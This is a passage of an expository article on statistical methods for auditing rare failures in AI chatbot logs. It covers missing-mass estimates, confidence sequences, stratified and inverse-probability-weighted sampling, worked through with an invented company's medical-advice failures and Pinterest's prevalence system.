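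*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next output contains any kind of failure absent from all earlier ones, without limiting the number of kinds. Statisticians call this probability the *missing mass*. Estimating it is like estimating the chance that the next animal in a survey belongs to a new species. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If 100,000 logs contain four kinds of failure that occur once each, the estimated missing mass is 4 in 100,000.

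The new method gave lower upper bounds than a simple method based on Good–Turing when tested on records of people working with coding agents. The new method still depends on correctly identifying failures. Li and colleagues describe an extension in which an AI judge replaces some of the expensive labels, but auditors need reliable labels for the rest.

### Repeated audits

A company that runs a service all year will probably audit it more than once. Suppose the invented company reviews 25,000 conversations every week. A week in which reviewers find no events gives a 95% upper bound of 12 in 100,000. In the least favourable case, each weekly bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so an average of 2.6 of the year's 52 bounds will be too low. If the weekly results are independent, about 93% of years will contain at least one such bound.

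This is a problem if the company claims that all 52 bounds are correct, or if a newspaper picks out the lowest, but not if readers treat each bound as one of a long series. To make the whole set correct with 95% probability, the company can divide the allowed 5% error probability by 52. The numerator for a clean week then rises from 3 to 6.95, and the weekly bound becomes 28 in 100,000.

Pooling the weeks gives a much lower bound. If all 52 samples are clean, the company has reviewed 1.3 million conversations without finding a failure, and the bound is 0.23 in 100,000. But this bound applies to the average rate over the year, weighted by the number of logs reviewed each week. A service with no failures for 51 weeks and a rate of 12 in 100,000 in the remaining week has the same average. To check whether a faulty update caused a bad week in March, the company still has to rely on the weekly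 bound.

In the OpenAI data, Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more during one model's deployment than they changed when a new model replaced it, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. A pooled bound suits a claim about a year's total, but weekly bounds are better for noticing problems.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Auditors may also look at results while they are still collecting a sample. Suppose the invented company plans to review 300,000 logs and allow no failures, but finds one. It switches to the plan that allows one failure, reads another 174,000 logs, finds no more failures and passes the service. Either plan is valid if the company chooses it in advance, but switching after seeing the result gives a bad service a second chance to pass.

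If the true rate equals the target, the service passes on the first attempt in 5% of audits and on the second in another 2.6%. If the company is also willing to continue to the plans for two and three failures, the total rises to 10.8%, more than twice the stated error rate. If it kept sampling forever and checked an ordinary 95% bound as it went, the bound would eventually fall below the true rate. The same problem arises in financial audits, and GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001), written for audits of US government agencies, tells auditors to consult a statistician before they continue testing a sample that has more errors than the plan allows.

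Checking results before an audit is finished is harmless in some cases. If a single failure means the service fails the audit, the company can check as often as it likes, because the service can pass only with a clean sample of the planned size. Giving up early is also safe, since it never lets a bad service pass. *CORE-RL* suggests extending a test only while early results leave a realistic chance of certification. This saves effort without weakening the guarantee, provided the service can pass only at one final sample size. The guarantee is weaker if every extension gives the service another chance to pass.

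*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes looking at the data to choose the sample size as a well-known form of "p-hacking", the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. According to the paper, people do this because researchers who fix the size beforehand may collect far too little data or far more than they need.

With a *confidence sequence*, auditors don't have to choose the number of logs in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each possible sample size, that are all correct together with at least 95% probability. Auditors can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and report the current bound. An ordinary interval doesn't allow this because, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, its 95% probability applies only to one sample size chosen beforehand.

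Auditors can construct such a sequence by imagining a gambler who bets that the failure rate is lower than some value *u*. Li and colleagues use bets of this kind. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes, for example, three quarters of it on each log. A clean log multiplies the money by 1 + 0.75*u*, a tiny gain, and a failure cuts it to about a quarter. If the true rate is *u* or higher, these bets do not make money on average, and by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 units. Auditors can therefore rule out *u* as soon as the money reaches 20.

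After *n* logs with *k* failures, the gambler has about e<sup>0.75*nu*</sup> × (1/4)<sup>*k*</sup> units. Setting this equal to 20 gives the upper bound:

*u* = (ln 20 + *k* ln 4) / (0.75*n*) ≈ (3.99 + 1.85*k*)/*n*.

| Failures found so far | Numerator with a fixed sample size | Numerator valid at every look | Logs needed to reach 1 in 100,000 at any look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.99 | 399,000 |
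| 1 | 4.74 | 5.84 | 584,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 7.69 | 769,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 9.54 | 954,000 |

For the invented audit of 100,000 clean logs, the bound rises from about 3,000 failures a month to 4,000. In return, the company can continue to 200,000 logs and report the new bound, even if it decides to continue after seeing the first result. Dividing the allowed error chance among a fixed number of looks would be less efficient here. With only four looks, each would have an error chance of 1.25%, and the numerator for a clean sample would be 4.38.

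The confidence sequence can also reduce the number of logs to review. Suppose the service has 250 failures a month and the company keeps reviewing until the bound falls to 1,000. The audit eventually passes, after about 743,000 logs on average. The fixed plan that allows three failures requires 775,000 logs and passes only 87% of the time. But some audits will need far more logs than the average, and if the true figure is above about 540 failures a month, the bound may never fall to the target with this particular sequence.

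Because the stake is fixed at three quarters, the bound settles at about 1.85 times the observed rate as failures accumulate, and reading more logs does not bring it closer. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives an example of a sequence with the same weakness, which is valid at every sample size but never shrinks to zero width. Li and colleagues deal with this by averaging over all stakes between zero and one. When auditors expect only a handful of failures, a single stake is simpler and works well, as long as they choose it before they read any logs.

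The gambler's calculation assumes a constant failure rate. If the company releases a new model halfway through, the clean logs from the old model still lower the bound even if the new one is worse, so the auditors have to start a new sequence with *n* back at zero.

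## Dividing the logs into risk groups before sampling

The plans so far give every conversation the same chance of selection, so reviewers spend most of their time on conversations that have nothing to do with medicines. To catch very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the bias this creates. *Stratified sampling* is a simple way to do both.

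### The procedure

1. A classifier gives every conversation in the sampling frame a *risk score*, an automatic estimate of how likely it is to contain the failure.
2. The auditors use the scores to divide the conversations into groups, called *strata*, and count the conversations in each.
3. They draw a simple random sample from each stratum, and reviewers label every sampled conversation.
4. They multiply the failure rate in each sample by that stratum's share of traffic and add up the results.

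Suppose the invented company's classifier flags 1% of the month's conversations. Suppose also that the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and that the classifier flags 90% of failures, although the auditors know neither figure. The 1 million flagged conversations then contain 900 failures, and the other 99 million contain 100.

A uniform sample of 100,000 conversations contains one failure on average. If the auditors draw 50,000 flagged and 50,000 unflagged conversations instead, they find about 45, nearly all of them flagged. Dividing 45 by 100,000 would make the failure rate look 45 times too high. The correct estimate, if all 45 are flagged, is

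0.01 × 45/50,000 + 0.99 × 0/50,000 = 0.9 in 100,000.

A poor classifier can make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people decide which logs are failures, as Wei, Zufall and Jia explain in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2024). Random selection makes the failure rate in each stratum's sample correct on average, and the auditors know each stratum's share of traffic exactly because they counted it. The estimate is unbiased only if the auditors settle the strata before they see any labels and sample from every stratum. If they skip the unflagged conversations, they miss 100 failures a month no matter how many flagged ones they read.

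### How much precision the flag adds

The *standard error* of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value, and the *relative standard error* is that distance as a share of the true value. For the uniform sample it is about 100%. For two strata with traffic shares *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub>, failure rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and sample sizes *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub>, the square of the standard error is

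*W*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *W*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*<sub>2</sub>.

With rates measured in failures per 100,000 conversations, the even split gives variance terms of 0.018 for the flagged stratum and 0.198 for the unflagged one. The square root of their sum is 0.46, so the relative standard error is about 46%.

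Finding 45 times as many failures only halves the error because most of the remaining error comes from estimating the few unflagged failures. Each failure found in the unflagged sample represents 1,980 failures a month, compared with 20 for each one found in the flagged sample. About 95% of audits find no unflagged failures and estimate the unflagged total as zero. Nearly all the rest find one and estimate the total as 1,980, when the true number is 100. Even if reviewers read all 1 million flagged conversations, the relative standard error would only fall from 46% to 44%.

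The auditors can reduce the standard error slightly by moving reviews to the unflagged stratum. *Neyman allocation* gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of reviews by making each stratum's sample proportional to its share of traffic times its standard deviation. For a rare failure, that standard deviation is close to √*p*, where *p* is the stratum's failure rate.

The flagged stratum has a failure rate about 890 times as high as the unflagged one, but its standard deviation is only about 30 times as high. The unflagged stratum is 99 times as large, so it should get about 76,800 reviews and the flagged stratum about 23,200. This allocation lowers the relative standard error to 41%. A uniform sample would need about 600,000 reviews to match that.

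The gain depends heavily on the flag. In the next table, the flag always covers 1% of traffic and the true failure rate stays at 1 in 100,000.

| Share of failures in the flagged part | Average number found with an even split | Relative standard error, even split | Relative standard error, Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 140% | 100% |
| 50% | 25 | 100% | 77% |
| 90% | 45 | 46% | 41% |
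| 99% | 50 | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, the flag is no better than chance, and the even split is worse than a uniform sample. Klaassen and Lenstra (2008), in *Why stratification may hurt, & how much*, prove that this always happens if all strata have the same rate and the sample sizes are not proportional to the stratum sizes. Proportional samples avoid this danger, but here they reduce the squared standard error by less than 0.1% with a flag that catches 90% of failures. Nearly all the benefit of stratifying comes from sampling the flagged part more heavily.

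The second row shows why a sampling plan should not be judged by the number of failures it finds. The even split finds 25 times as many failures as a uniform sample, but its estimate of the overall rate is no more precise.

### Choosing the allocation in practice

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the audit is trying to measure. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) describes a common solution, which is to label a small pilot sample from each stratum, estimate the standard deviations, and allocate the remaining reviews accordingly. The pilot must be large enough to give reliable estimates but small enough to leave most of the budget for the improved allocation.

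A pilot of reasonable size gives the auditors almost no information about very rare failures. A pilot of 1,000 conversations from each stratum would contain, on average, 0.9 failures in the flagged stratum and 0.001 in the unflagged one. If the auditors find none, both estimated standard deviations are zero, and they cannot use the formula to divide the remaining reviews between the strata.

Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot sample. If neither pilot contains a real failure, the two strata look equally risky and the formula gives proportional samples. The invented company would do better to base the allocation on earlier audits or a rough guess. A wrong guess does not bias the estimate and may not reduce its precision much. The relative standard error stays between 41% and 46% when the flagged stratum gets anywhere from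 10,000 to 50,000 of the 100,000 reviews.

### Measured savings in content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but it does not define accuracy. The ordinary meaning, the share of items classified correctly, can be misleading. Wei and colleagues built a keyword filter for a set of 1.7 million news comments. It classified nearly 95% of them correctly, mainly because most were harmless, but it caught only a third of the toxic ones.

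Wei and colleagues propose that platforms report *precision*, the share of removed items that actually broke the rules, and *recall*, the share of rule-breaking items that the system removed. Recall is harder to measure because it requires an estimate of how many violations the system missed. They recommend stratified sampling to make this estimate cheaper, so that reporting does not overburden companies.

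In a simulation with the news comments, 4.1% of the comments that passed the filter were toxic. The aim was to estimate this rate to within a fifth of its value. The best combination of strata and allocation needed up to half as many labels as uniform sampling, while the worst saved no labels. Using more strata helped only up to a point, because each stratum needed its own pilot sample.

Wei and colleagues then estimated how common personal attacks were in six Reddit forums. They divided the visible comments from each forum into eight equal-sized strata by risk score and labelled 50 comments from each stratum. From these labels, they calculated that stratified sampling would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than uniform sampling. The number would fall from 2,455 to 2,078 in r/wow and from 2,567 to 1,488 in r/pcmasterrace. These savings came even though the classifier had been trained on comments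 from a different forum.

These savings are projections from the pilot labels, and personal attacks made up between 1.5% and 7% of comments, so the savings are only limited evidence about failures thousands of times rarer. The invented company saves more because its flag catches 90% of failures while marking only 1% of traffic, which a real flag may not do.

### When no stratum contains a failure

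For violations that people view very rarely, Meta's *prevalence metric* says that the company can estimate only an upper limit. The invented company is in the same position if it draws 50,000 conversations from each stratum and finds no failures. At low rates, the probability of this result is close to

e<sup>−(*n*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>.

The auditors cannot rule out any pair of rates that makes this probability at least 5%, which means any pair for which *n*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> is at most about 3. The upper bound is the largest overall rate, *W*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *W*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>, among these pairs.

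In other words, the true rates could produce up to three failures on average in samples of this size, and the auditors do not know which stratum those failures would come from. If all three came from the flagged stratum, the service would have 60 failures a month. If all three came from the unflagged stratum, it would have 5,940. The auditors have to allow for the second possibility, so the bound is 5.9 in 100,000. For any number of strata, it is about

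3 × the largest value of *W*/*n* in any stratum.

A uniform sample of the same size gives a bound of 3 in 100,000. The even split finds far more failures when most of them are in the flagged part, but when it finds none, its bound is almost twice as high.

Without further assumptions, no allocation can give a lower bound than uniform sampling. With proportional samples, *W*/*n* is 1 in 100,000 in both strata. Giving one stratum more reviews leaves fewer for the other, which raises the other's *W*/*n* and therefore the bound.

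This calculation is a simple case of a method that Robert Buehler published in 1957. The auditors rank all possible samples from most to least reassuring. They keep every combination of group failure rates that gives more than a 5% chance of a sample at least as reassuring as theirs, and report the highest overall failure rate among these combinations. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) shows that no bound that follows the same ranking can be lower and still keep the 95% guarantee.

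Li gives an example of a machine that works only if both of its parts work. One part has passed six tests out of six and the other eight out of eight. At 90% confidence, the machine's reliability is at least 68.1%, the same limit as for a single part that passed six tests, so the other part's two extra tests make no difference. Similarly, raising the number of clean flagged conversations from 50,000 to 500,000 would not lower the invented company's bound.

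The method still gives a tighter bound than calculating a separate bound for each stratum and combining them. In Li's example, separate limits for the two parts, adjusted so that both hold together, give a reliability of only 41.7%. For the invented audit, two separate 97.5% bounds add up to 7.4 in 100,000, compared with 5.9 in 100,000 from the method.

### When only the flagged stratum contains failures

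Once the auditors find failures, the bound depends on how they rank the possible samples. Goldwasser (2026), in *A Novel Convolution-Based Stratified Attribute Estimator for QRE Determination*, applies a similar method to US tax credits for research. A company checks a stratified sample of its projects and counts as errors those that do not qualify. The method considers every combination of errors across the strata that would produce so few sample errors at least 5% of the time, and picks the one least favourable to the company. It ranks samples by their total number of errors, regardless of stratum.

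That ranking would work badly for the invented audit. Suppose reviewers find 45 flagged failures and no unflagged ones. Ranking by the total gives this sample the same rank as one with 45 *unflagged* failures, so the bound is about 114 in 100,000. Ranking samples by the weighted estimate instead lowers the bound to about 6.6 in 100,000. The auditors can then report an estimate of 900 failures a month and an upper bound of about 6,600.

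The usual formula for a stratified sample gives an upper limit of only about 1,120 a month, because it allows for no sampling error in the unflagged stratum, where the sample contained no failures. The same mistake occurs with a uniform sample that contains no failures, but it is harder to notice here because the 45 flagged failures produce an interval that looks reasonable.

If the flag caught only half of the 1,000 failures, the usual formula would give a limit that is too low in about 77% of audits. *First-Crossing Reduction and Inference for No-Rescue Effects under Deterministic Rescue* (2026) reports a similar result from 20,000 simulated samples that averaged 0.5 events each. The usual formula gave a correct upper limit in only 39.5% of them. The bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed one, did no better.

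### What a reliable flag would allow

The bound is as high as 5.9 in 100,000 because the flag might miss nearly every failure. It falls to about 0.07 in 100,000 if the auditors can show that the flag has a *sensitivity* of at least 90%, meaning that it catches at least 90% of failures. A clean sample of 50,000 flagged conversations limits the flagged failures to 60 a month, so the total would be at most 60/0.9, or about 67 a month.

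| Assumed minimum sensitivity of the flag | Upper bound per 100,000 | Upper bound per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 5,940 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 550 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 120 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 67 |

A flag that covers 1% of traffic and catches 1% of failures is no better than chance, so assuming a sensitivity of only 1% gives the same bound as a uniform sample. Raising the assumed minimum sensitivity from 1% to 10% removes 2,450 failures from the monthly bound, while raising it from 50% to 90% removes only about 50. The company therefore needs good evidence that the flag does not miss most failures, but it does not need a precise estimate of the sensitivity.

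### Testing the flag

The auditors could try to support the 90% figure by running the classifier on known failures. If it flags 29 out of 29, the exact zero-count formula gives 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of failures. If it misses one, they need 46 examples in total for the same result.

The test has its own chance of error, which adds to the log sample's. To keep the total at 5%, the auditors can allow 2.5% for each. They then need 36 examples, all flagged, and the bound rises from 67 to 82 failures a month. This is a small change, but the calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of the failures in real use.

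Such a sample is hard to get. With 1,000 failures among 100 million conversations, reviewers would have to read about 2.9 million randomly drawn conversations to find 29 failures. They could instead show that no more than 100 failures a month are unflagged, but they would have to read about 3 million unflagged conversations and find no failures. If they read 3 million conversations drawn from all traffic and found no failures, the company could report an upper bound of 0.1 failures per 100,000 conversations without using the flag.

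Red-team examples take much less work, but they may make the flag look better than it is. The company may have trained the classifier on the same or similar examples. Red-team examples also tend to be clear cases, such as a direct instruction to stop taking a tablet. In real use, the chatbot might gradually come to agree, over forty messages, with a user's reasons for stopping, or give the advice in a language that the red team did not test.

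Suppose the flag catches 95% of the red team's examples but only 20% of real failures. A company that relied on the 90% figure would report a bound of 67 failures a month, when the correct bound is about 290.

Failures from earlier monitoring are even less suitable if the flag helped to find them. When reviewers read only flagged conversations, every failure they find is flagged, so the measured sensitivity is 100% however many failures the flag misses. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Facebook, 2021) discusses a similar figure. Of the hate speech the company removed, its systems had detected over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. The company said it focused on how much hate speech people still saw, because the detection rate did not show what it was missing.

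Failures found without the flag are better evidence. The auditors could check how many confirmed user complaints the classifier would have flagged, or look for failures with a second classifier that works differently, as in the Ash audit. But either method can miss the same failures that the first classifier misses. Users who trust bad medical advice may not complain about it, and both classifiers may perform poorly on long conversations.

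The auditors can depend less on the mix of examples if they test each kind of failure separately. If the flag catches at least 90% of each kind, such as blunt instructions, gradual agreement and advice in each language, then it catches at least 90% of any mixture of them. With ten kinds, the auditors need about 51 examples of each, all flagged, to have 95% confidence in all ten results at once. The examples still have to resemble real failures, and the test cannot cover a kind that nobody thought of. A public report should therefore give both the bound that doesn't rely on the assumed catch rate and the lower one that does.

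### Finding failures or bounding them

The best allocation depends on what the company wants from the audit. The next table compares five ways to divide 100,000 reviews. The second and third columns use the original example, with 1,000 failures a month and 90% of them flagged. The last two columns give the 95% bound on failures per 100,000 conversations if reviewers find none.

| Flagged / unflagged reviews | Average number of failures found | Relative standard error | Bound with no assumption | Bound if the flag catches at least 90% |
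|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 99,000 | 1 | 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 / 90,000 | 9 | 45% | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 23,200 / 76,800 | 21 | 41% | 3.9 | 0.14 |
| 50,000 / 50,000 | 45 | 46% | 5.9 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 / 0 | 90 | no valid estimate | none | 0.03 |

A team that wants failures to study and fix should read mainly flagged conversations. Reading only those finds the most failures, but any claim about the whole service then depends entirely on the flag's sensitivity.

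For a company that also wants to publish a bound, the second row is a good compromise. Moving 9,000 reviews from the unflagged to the flagged stratum cuts the relative standard error from 100% to 45%, slightly lower than with the even split, and raises the assumption-free bound by only a tenth. If the flag is as good as the company hopes, reviewers would also find about nine failures instead of one. If the flag is no better than chance, the relative standard error is about 104%, compared with 140% for the even split.

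## Giving each log its own chance of selection

Splitting the logs into flagged and unflagged groups discards most of the detail in a risk score. A conversation that barely crosses the threshold has the same chance of selection as one with the highest possible score. Auditors can instead give each log its own selection probability. They then correct for the unequal chances by weighting each sampled log by the inverse of its probability, a method called *inverse-probability weighting*.

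Pinterest has sampled this way every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Pinterest uses it to look for content that breaks its rules rather than for failures of an AI system, but the problem is similar because violations are rare and labels cost money.

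### How Pinterest's system works

The system estimates *prevalence*, the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. If item *j* had *C<sub>j</sub>* views, and *Y<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the prevalence is

*θ* = Σ*C<sub>j</sub>Y<sub>j</sub>* / Σ*C<sub>j</sub>*.

The first step gives each item a weight based on its views and its risk score *s<sub>j</sub>*:

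*w<sub>j</sub>* = *C<sub>j</sub><sup>ν</sup>*(*s<sub>j</sub><sup>γ</sup>* + *ε*).

The exponents *ν* and *γ* control how strongly views and risk affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1, so the weight is close to views multiplied by score. The small constant *ε* is the *floor*, which gives even an item with a score of zero some chance of selection. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median score.

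In the second step, each item's probability of selection on each draw is its share of the total weight, *p<sub>j</sub>* = *w<sub>j</sub>*/Σ*w<sub>k</sub>*. Pinterest has tens of millions of items a day, so it avoids holding the whole list in memory. As each item passes, the program picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1, computes −ln(*U*)/*w<sub>j</sub>*, and keeps the *n* items with the smallest results so far. Items with larger weights are more likely to have small results and be kept.

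In the third step, a large language model labels each sampled item by comparing it with the written policy. The model does not use the risk score to choose the label, but its labeling errors can bias the estimate.

The last step divides each observation by its selection probability. For *n* draws in which an item can come up more than once, the *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator* of the total number of violating views is

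(1/*n*) Σ *C<sub>i</sub>Y<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*,

where the sum runs over the draws. Pinterest divides this by an estimate of all views, which it calculates from the same sample in the same way.

A platform with four items shows how the correction works. The floor is small enough to ignore here.

| Item | Views | Risk score | Weight | Chance on each draw | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
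| A | 600 | 0.10 | 60 | 30% | no |
| B | 300 | 0.20 | 60 | 30% | no |
| C | 80 | 0.75 | 60 | 30% | yes |
| D | 20 | 1.00 | 20 | 10% | yes |

The violating items have 100 of the 1,000 views, so the true prevalence is 10%. Suppose ten draws select A, B and C three times each and D once. Four of the ten draws are violations, but the estimated number of violating views is

(3 × 80/0.3 + 20/0.1)/10 = 100,

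which gives the correct 10%. Other samples would give higher or lower figures, but their average is exactly 100. An item contributes *C<sub>j</sub>Y<sub>j</sub>*/*p<sub>j</sub>* with probability *p<sub>j</sub>*, so the selection probability cancels out.

The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* also works when each item can enter the sample only once. It divides each item's value by the chance that the item appears in the sample at all, and counts each distinct item once. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* compares it with the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator on three farms that produce 42 units of wheat in total. With two draws that allow repeats, both estimators average 42, but their variances are 35 for Hansen–Hurwitz and 146 for Horvitz–Thompson. Neither is better in every case. When each log has a tiny chance of selection, repeats are rare and the two give almost the same result.

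### What the scores gain in practice

In three policy areas at Pinterest, using the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential.

Dobi and colleagues also report typical daily samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items, which let Pinterest detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. Detecting changes that small requires at least about 500 violations in each day's sample. The invented audit would find one failure on average if it sampled uniformly, so the Pinterest results are good evidence for the method only where positives are fairly plentiful.

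### Effective sample size and tuning

Very unequal weights waste labels. The usual measure of this is Leslie Kish's *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted logs that would give the same precision. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of the *i*th sampled log in the final estimate, the formula is

ESS = (Σ*a<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup> / Σ*a<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>.

With equal weights, the ESS is *n*. If 99 logs have weight 1 and one has weight 100, the ESS is 199<sup>2</sup>/10,099, or about 4, because the heavy log dominates and the other 99 add little.

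For a new policy, Dobi and colleagues recommend running the system for a few days with *γ* = 0, which ignores the risk score, and with *γ* = 1. The team then raises *γ* until the sample contains enough violations, but stops before the ESS falls below a minimum based on the precision the team needs.

They tested this advice on an invented population of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. For each setting, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items. In the next table, the share of violations for *γ* = 2 comes from the score distributions they specify.

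| Exponent on the risk score, *γ* | Violations in the sample | ESS as a share of the sample | Width of the 95% interval, relative to *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 100% | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 43% | 1 |
| 2 | about 5% | 8% | about 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | about 1% | 2.9 |

At *γ* = 4, one draw in five is a violation, but the interval is wider than it is without a risk score. A few items with low scores have very large weights, and the estimate depends on whether they enter the sample. The average estimate was also 7.5% too high. Dobi and colleagues attribute this to dividing by an estimated total, which becomes unstable when the ESS is very small. Auditors of usage logs can avoid that problem because they know the total number of conversations.

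The best exponent *γ* depends on how the score relates to the probability of a violation. If the score equaled that probability, the best *γ* would be 1/2, for the same reason that Neyman allocation uses a square root. In the simulation, only 0.5% of items with a score of 0.5 are violations, so the score understates the differences in risk and a higher exponent works better.

The ESS can also miss a loss of precision. In a second simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores increasingly worse at separating violations from harmless items. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider when it was severe. The ESS stayed at 43% of the sample and then rose to 49%. It missed the loss of precision because it depends on the weights of all sampled items, whereas the interval widened because fewer violations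 were found. Pinterest therefore monitors the number of violations as well. Elvira, Martino and Robert argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) that the ESS formula rests on so many assumptions that it is hard to regard as even a reasonable approximation.

This way of tuning needs violations to count, and, as with strata, a pilot for the invented audit would probably contain none.

### When one failure dominates the estimate

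In an audit of usage logs, every conversation counts once, so the estimator is simpler. Let *r* be a log's *relative chance*, its selection probability divided by the probability it would have under uniform sampling. Each failure in a sample of *n* logs then adds 1/(*nr*) to the estimated failure rate.

Suppose auditors make 10,000 draws and find one failure, in a log with *r* = 0.01. The estimated failure rate is 1/(10,000 × 0.01), or 1%, which would mean a million failures a month for the invented service. Under uniform sampling, one failure in 10,000 draws would give an estimate of 0.01%.

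The opposite error is far more common. Suppose 100 of the service's 1,000 monthly failures are in logs with *r* = 0.01, and the auditors make 100,000 draws. About one audit in 1,000 finds one of these failures, which adds 100,000 failures a month to the estimate. The other 999 audits miss all 100. The estimator is unbiased because these errors average out over many audits, but the company will probably run only a few.

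After a surprising rise in the estimate, Pinterest has experts check the violations that influenced it most. This can catch a false alarm with a large weight, but no check of the sample can reveal a large-weight violation that was not sampled. The estimated standard error does not reveal it either. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes how a sample with many events of moderate weight can produce a small estimated variance even when the estimate is far too low. According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), a small estimated variance is necessary for an accurate estimate but does not guarantee one.

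### The bound when the sample contains no failures

If the sample contains no violations, Pinterest's formula gives an interval from zero to zero, like the textbook formula for a uniform sample. Resampling the day's items, which Pinterest also does, gives the same result because no new sample contains violations either.

Auditors can derive a valid upper bound from the selection probabilities. On each draw, the chance of selecting a failure is *q*, the sum of the selection probabilities of all failures in the logs. If *n* draws contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on *q* of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

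Let *p*<sub>min</sub> be the smallest selection probability of any log. If the logs contain *D* failures, *q* is at least *D* × *p*<sub>min</sub>, so *D* can be no more than about 3/(*n* × *p*<sub>min</sub>). Dividing by the number of logs, *N*, gives the bound on the failure rate:

(3/*n*) × (1/*N*)/*p*<sub>min</sub> = 3/(*n* × *r*<sub>min</sub>).

This is the rule of three multiplied by the ratio of the uniform selection probability to the smallest one. As with strata, the auditors have to allow for all the failures being among the logs they were least likely to select.

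A method for death rates leads to the same bound. *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* (Talih, Anderson and Parker, 2022) compares methods for rates that weight some age groups more heavily than others. The Fay–Feuer method calculates the upper limit as if one more death had occurred in the group with the largest weight. With no deaths, the one-sided 95% limit is about three times that weight. In a log audit, the largest possible weight of a failure is 1/(*n* × *r*<sub>min</sub>), which gives the formula above.

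The Fay–Feuer method also works when the sample contains failures. For the earlier stratified sample with 45 flagged failures and no unflagged ones, it gives a bound of about 6.7 in 100,000, close to the 6.6 from ranking samples by the weighted estimate. Nobody has proved that the method always stays within its error limit, but Talih and colleagues report that it did in every published simulation they considered. The three newer methods they tested sometimes exceeded the limit.

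### Setting the floor

The choice of *ε* matters much more for an audit that finds no failures than it does for Pinterest, because the smallest selection probability determines the bound. Dobi and colleagues advise setting *ε* to a small value below the lowest observed score, which is enough to keep every item selectable. They use one millionth in their simulations.

Suppose most of the invented company's conversations score zero, the average score is 0.001 and *γ* is 1. If *ε* is one millionth, a conversation that scores zero has about a thousandth of the chance of selection it would have under uniform sampling. A clean sample of 100,000 then gives a bound of 3%, the same as 100 clean conversations drawn uniformly. Raising *ε* to 0.001 lowers the bound to 6 in 100,000. Scores could plausibly be this low, since *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a related paper about the Pinterest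 system, describes that system's scores as heavily skewed toward low values.

If only a few logs have the smallest selection probability, the auditors can calculate a tighter upper bound on the number of failures. They sort the logs from least to most likely to be selected and add up the selection probabilities until the total reaches 3/*n*. The number of logs added is the largest number of failures compatible with a clean sample. In Pinterest's simulated population, a clean sample of 10,000 drawn with *γ* = 1 would give an upper bound of about 1% of views, compared with 0.03% from sampling by views alone.

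The shortcut 3/ESS is unsafe. If 1% of logs have a hundredth of their uniform chance and the rest have almost equal chances, the ESS is about half the sample size. For the invented audit, the shortcut would then give about 6 in 100,000, but the correct bound is 300 in 100,000.

### Mixing in uniform draws

A simple way to set the floor is to draw a fixed share of the sample uniformly and the rest by risk score. If half the draws are uniform, every log has at least half the chance it would have under uniform sampling. A sample with no failures then gives a bound of at most 6/*n*, and no failure has a weight of more than 2/*n*, however uneven the risk-weighted draws are. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses such a mixture to keep small scores from making its estimates unstable, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calls the same idea *defensive sampling*.

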